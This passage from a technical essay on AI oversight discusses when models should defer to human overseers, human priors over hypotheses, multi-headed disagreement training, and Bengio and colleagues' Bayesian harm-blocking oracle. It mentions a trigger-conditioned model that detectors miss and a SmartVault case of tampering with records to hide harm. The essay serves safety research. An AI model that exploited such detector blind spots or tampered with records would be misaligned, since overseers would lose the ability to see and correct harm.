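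In the earlier example of a service with 10 million cases a day, the detector would flag about 500,000 cases if none were new and about 509,000 if 10,000 were. The standard deviation of the count is only about 700, so the increase is obvious before anyone reads a case. People can then use z* to label 1,000 of the flagged cases, about 19 of which will be new. A random sample of 1,000 from the whole day would contain about one new case.

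But the count can mislead. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 5.1 per cent, the detector would flag 10,000 more cases on a day with nothing new. The detector can also miss an important change. Christiano's example was a model that changes its behaviour when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, and a detector might treat that input like any other text with long numbers. This detector also cannot find mistakes in z*, because people used z* to label the sample.

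### Giving the overseer the hypothesis

In the earlier example, deferring to a labeller who did not know dog breeds nearly doubled the cost, while deferring to one with a good guide halved it. That guide could be z*. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes says overseers need access to everything their models know. Otherwise a model could suggest plans that look good to the overseers but have serious negative consequences.

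Developers could do this without implementing all of imitative generalization. They would still have to search for z*, but an ordinary model could answer the familiar cases, and people would consult z* only for the flagged ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the service needed 81 reviewers at two minutes per case. If consulting z* adds ten minutes per case, it would need about 490.

Asking related questions together would reduce that time, since an overseer who has found the right passage can use it to answer several of them. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar method by Hoque and others (2021). An imitator starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps asking until the estimate falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts the overseer less often.

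Deferring helps less if the model also learned from z*. Suppose z* gives the wrong breed for 8 in every 100 flagged photographs. A model trained to imitate people who use z* will tend to get those 8 wrong, and so will an overseer who trusts z*. Deferring then corrects only the cases where the model failed to imitate people. An overseer who knows something about dogs should therefore answer before consulting z*, so that developers can see where the overseer and z* disagree.

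z* may also say nothing about a new kind of case. A person can often tell that a guide to dog breeds doesn't cover a photograph of a fox. When people label the sample from D′, developers could let them answer "the guide does not settle this" and train the model to predict that answer too. The model would then learn when to defer from human judgements about D′, and developers could measure how well it does so on held-out cases. This would not help when the guide seems to settle a question but is wrong.

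### Asking where plausible hypotheses disagree

Both combinations rely on a single z*. Developers could instead keep every hypothesis that people find plausible after seeing how well it fits D. Cohen's learner already does this with some prior, which the human prior could replace. As before, the learner gives each answer the lowest probability assigned to it by any hypothesis whose weight passes the α test, and asks the overseer with the remaining probability.

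Suppose hypothesis A describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and B adds that it has blue eyes. The dog in the meadow has brown eyes. After training on D, the weights and predictions are:

| Hypothesis | Weight | "Husky" | "Not a husky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wolf-like dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B: wolf-like dog with blue eyes | 0.099 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| White pixels | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

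The remaining weight, about 0.001, is spread over other unlikely rules. With α = 0.01, the learner keeps only A and B. The lowest probabilities are 0.40 for "husky" and 0.05 for "not a husky", so it asks with probability

1 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.55.

Now suppose a non-human prior had left the white-pixel rule with a weight of 0.5, and A and B with about half their former weights. The learner keeps all three. The lowest probability for "husky" falls to 0.02, so the learner asks with probability 1 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.93.

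If the overseer always answers correctly, the final label is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both cases. The human prior makes the learner less likely to defer to the overseer on this photograph, but it doesn't make the label more accurate.

Even the saving in questions is small when there is only one absurd rule. With the non-human prior, the learner drops the white-pixel rule after two answers of "husky" and drops B after a third. With the human prior, it also needs three answers to drop B, so under either prior it asks three questions about such photographs before it stops.

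The human prior avoids more questions when there are many absurd rules that fail on different photographs. If 40 such rules had a weight of 0.0125 each, the learner would need about one question to eliminate each. A human prior that gave each rule a weight of one in a million would avoid all 40 questions. This is a mild version of Christiano's case in which every bad hypothesis fails on a different decision. A higher prior weight for the true hypothesis also lowers the theorem's limit on how often the learner asks.

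### When the data outweigh the prior

Keeping several hypotheses also helps when D slightly favours the wrong one. In the earlier example, the white-pixel rule's score overtook the sensible rule's after 360 photographs, so a search for a single z* would then have chosen the white-pixel rule.

If these are the only two rules, a learner with α = 0.01 keeps both when D has between 269 and 451 photographs. Within that range it often asks about a husky on grass. With fewer photographs it follows the sensible rule alone, and with more it follows the white-pixel rule alone and mislabels the husky without asking. Lowering α to 10⁻⁶ widens the range to 84 to 636 photographs. At 1,000 photographs, the learner would need an α of about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the sensible rule.

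But an answer about a husky on grass is much stronger evidence than another photograph from D. If the sensible rule gives "husky" a probability of 0.95 and the white-pixel rule gives it 0.02, one answer offsets the white-pixel rule's advantage on about 77 photographs from D. Nine answers would more than cancel the white-pixel rule's lead at 1,000 photographs. So a learner that asks a few questions early can avoid an error that a larger D would make permanent. Developers who already have photographs from D′ could collect those answers before they train on the rest of D.

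### When the true rule seems absurd

The human prior causes harm when people find the truth hard to believe. Suppose some huskies have short, curly coats, and people give this idea a weight of only 0.0001. D has no such dogs, so training barely changes that weight. When a photograph of one arrives after training, A gives "husky" a probability of 0.03, B gives it 0.02, and the true rule gives it 0.98.

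With α = 0.01, the learner drops the true rule. The lowest probabilities from A and B are 0.02 for "husky" and 0.97 for "not a husky", so the learner asks only 1 per cent of the time and answers "not a husky" by itself 97 per cent of the time. People using A to do random checks would agree with the learner.

Developers could lower α, but the theorem about keeping the true hypothesis requires an α of one in a million to protect a rule of this weight with 99 per cent probability. At that α, the learner would also keep the white-pixel rule from the first example and again ask about the husky in the meadow 93 per cent of the time. The human prior safely reduces the number of questions only if people rank the truth well above the absurd rules.

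Asking about a few randomly chosen photographs would help. If an overseer with the pedigree records labelled two curly-coated huskies correctly, the true rule's weight would rise to about 0.1, and the learner would start to keep it. But if 1 per cent of photographs showed such dogs and the learner asked about a random 1 per cent of photographs, it would need to see about 20,000 photographs to get those two answers.

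The overseer also has to know the right answer. If people cannot see that a diamond is missing, each answer they give supports the hypothesis that best predicts human opinion. The disagreement may still help people decide which case to investigate with a better instrument or an experiment.

### Training networks to disagree

Ordinary training produces one network, so developers need some way to find the alternatives. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained a single network with several outputs, called heads, that agree on D and differ on D′. They use labelled examples from D and unlabelled examples from D′, and minimise

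errors on D + λ₁ · shared information on D′ + λ₂ · imbalance on D′.

Shared information measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that uses the same feature as the first but always gives the opposite answer. Its answers would completely reveal the first head's, so the method penalises it. The imbalance term discourages a head from giving the same answer to everything in D′, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the two terms.

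A person then labels the examples from D′ on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues also propose a way to choose a head without labels from D′. A person looks at maps showing which parts of an image each head uses, and picks the head that uses the relevant part. This is a simple use of human judgement about which hypothesis makes sense.

One of their tests closely resembles the husky problem. Every waterbird in the labelled data appears against water and every landbird against land, while the unlabelled data mix them. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handles worst:

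| Method, with two heads or networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 82.4% |

Choosing the best member barely helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both members had learned to rely on the background. This supports the earlier argument about ensembles whose members all learn the snow rule. Lee and colleagues' method used four labels from the target data and beat two other methods that used 128.

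They also joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that in training the digit always predicted the vehicle. On new combinations, their method was right more than 75 per cent of the time, while existing methods did no better than guessing. One label was enough to find the better head. For a single training image, they showed maps on which one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A person who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could choose between the heads without any labels from D′.

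Results on other data were mixed. On tumour images from an unseen hospital, the method reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, against 86.7 per cent for the best of the five alternatives. On a set of celebrity faces, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0 per cent. A competing method reached 81.1 per cent when the researchers tuned it with labels for each group, but 40.6 per cent without those labels.

The method depends on D′ containing cases where the possible rules give different answers. If every husky in D′ also stood on snow, training would do little to make the heads separate coat from background. The method also discards all but one head before the system is used. Developers could instead keep the heads and defer to a human when the heads disagree, which would catch later cases that the first few labels did not settle.

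Kosoy suggested a test for single cases in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Developers would train a second model to give the opposite prediction, and compare how long its training took or how large its weights became. If the second model was about as easy to train, the data would not determine the answer. This test measures how plausible the opposite prediction is under the network's inductive bias. A version with a human prior would search for the most believable z that gives the opposite answer, and defer if people found that z plausible enough. Either version needs a new search for every case, so it would suit only rare and important decisions.

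### Judging hypotheses too large to read

People can compare one-sentence rules about huskies, but a hypothesis as large as a library is harder to assess. Irving, Shah and Hubinger discussed this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains in detail. Irving looked for a way to use judgements about at most n statements at a time to calculate the probability that every statement in the hypothesis z is true.

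Irving's example shows why the hope that each statement depends on only a few others is unlikely to hold. Language models can often produce sentences from points in a continuous internal space. Moving through that space in small steps could gradually turn "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" into "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". Neighbouring sentences mean almost the same thing, though distant ones are nearly independent. Because of this smoothness, which gives the post its name, a statement can depend on a very large number of others, and no clear boundary divides the statements into independent groups.

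An earlier experiment by Bowman and others produced sequences of this kind. Nearly all the intermediate sentences were grammatical, but in one sequence "i can't do it" came immediately before "i can do it". If z could produce both statements, its prior would be zero unless it also assigned each one a probability.

*Notes* uses a four-sided die to show that judgements about pairs of statements do not determine the probability of the whole. In a variant of its example, the three statements are that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". Each has a probability of one half, and any two are both true with a probability of one quarter, but all three are never true together. If the third statement is "1 or 4" instead, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three are true whenever the roll is 1. A person who judges at most two statements at a time cannot tell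 an impossible hypothesis from one with a probability of one quarter. In a debate about how plausible z is, a dishonest debater could exploit this by citing only judgements about pairs.

Irving and Shah think the next step is to understand which patterns of dependence allow such arguments. Researchers could then try to prevent them or show that a short counterargument always exists.

Small errors in the human prior would also affect when the learner asks. With α = 0.01, the learner drops a hypothesis that deserves as much weight as its best rival if the prior makes its weight about a hundred times too low. If z has a thousand statements and people underrate each by half a per cent, the errors multiply to a factor of about 150, which is enough for the learner to drop such a hypothesis.

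In a comment on *Notes*, Irving said it was hard to see how people could interpret a model's statistical knowledge without some simplifying assumption. He saw two remaining ways to make the system safe:

- The gap between the simplified account and what the model sees is smaller than the available safety margin.
- Some method of eliciting latent knowledge works, and developers can restrict the model to acting only on knowledge that people can interpret.

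If the readable account predicts a bridge's loads to within 5 per cent and engineers build the bridge to hold twice the expected load, the safety margin covers whatever the account leaves out. But to rely on such a margin, developers would have to know that the account's error stays small on D′, where they have no verified answers. A detector could show that conditions had changed, but not how large the error had become.

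Restricting the model to interpretable knowledge is closer to deferral. The system would act alone when z contained all the reasons for an action, and otherwise abstain or ask. It would have to recognise when a plan depended on something outside z, even if the situation looked familiar. It would also lose any advantage from knowledge people could not interpret. Irving thought z would probably closely reflect the network's weights, which would narrow the gap but make z harder to read.

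### Blocking an action when any plausible theory predicts harm

Asking a person is little use if the person cannot see the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking the action instead. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead rejects every action whose risk exceeds a set limit by its most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk of any action it allows is within that limit.

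Their learner keeps theories by the same α rule as Cohen's, but then takes the highest probability of harm where Cohen's takes the lowest probability of each answer. Let w be the true theory's prior weight. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true risk ≤ highest risk that any kept theory predicts.

Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.90 and puts the risk of an action at 0.1 per cent, and another has a weight of 0.099 and puts it at 20 per cent. The weighted average is about 2 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, a system that uses the average allows the action, while a system that uses the highest risk blocks it.

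Bengio and colleagues also prove that, for i.i.d. data, the true theory eventually receives nearly all the weight. This result requires every theory to predict a different distribution of data, which excludes two husky rules that fit D identically. Their result for changing data has no such requirement, so it can apply to the husky on grass.

The same result is relevant to the SmartVault. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm has occurred with one that predicts when the recording system will report it. While the recording system works, both theories make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. With a small enough α, the learner very probably keeps both. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can block the first attempt without a person recognising the tampering, provided it predicts the tampering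 correctly. If tampering happens anyway, the false records become evidence against the true theory.

A human prior could help here by giving enough weight to the theory about actual harm, which neither more data nor honest labels would do while the two theories made the same predictions. But that theory is hard to specify. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something whose probability a system can estimate.

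They tested the method on a game with ten possible actions. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward for each action, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. Across 10,000 games, an α close to 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. An α close to 0 blocked almost everything, which led to few explosions but also little reward. Intermediate values performed much like averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

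With that uniform prior, a guarantee that holds 95 per cent of the time needs an α below about 0.00005. If a human prior gave the true list a weight of 0.1, α could be 100 times larger, and the system would need to keep fewer pessimistic theories. Bengio and colleagues did not test this. When their system blocked every action, the game ended without the system asking anyone. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit the excess caution.

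### Testing a human prior and deferral together

None of the experiments described above tests a human prior over hypotheses together with deferral during use. Ellis fitted a prior to people's judgements, but his system did not ask for help. In Cohen and colleagues' travel agency experiment, the learner asked an overseer for help, but both the overseer and the list of hypotheses were artificial. Lee and colleagues used human input only once, to choose a head before use, and Bengio and colleagues' agent had no overseer to ask.

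Researchers could run a small test with the bird photographs. They could write a few hundred possible rules, have people judge how plausible each one is, and compare a prior based on those judgments with a uniform one at several values of α. For each prior, they would count the learner's questions and the mistakes it made without asking. Some of the correct rules should surprise people, because a test with only intuitive rules would favour the human prior. The overseers should also include people who do not know the birds, some with a guide and some without.
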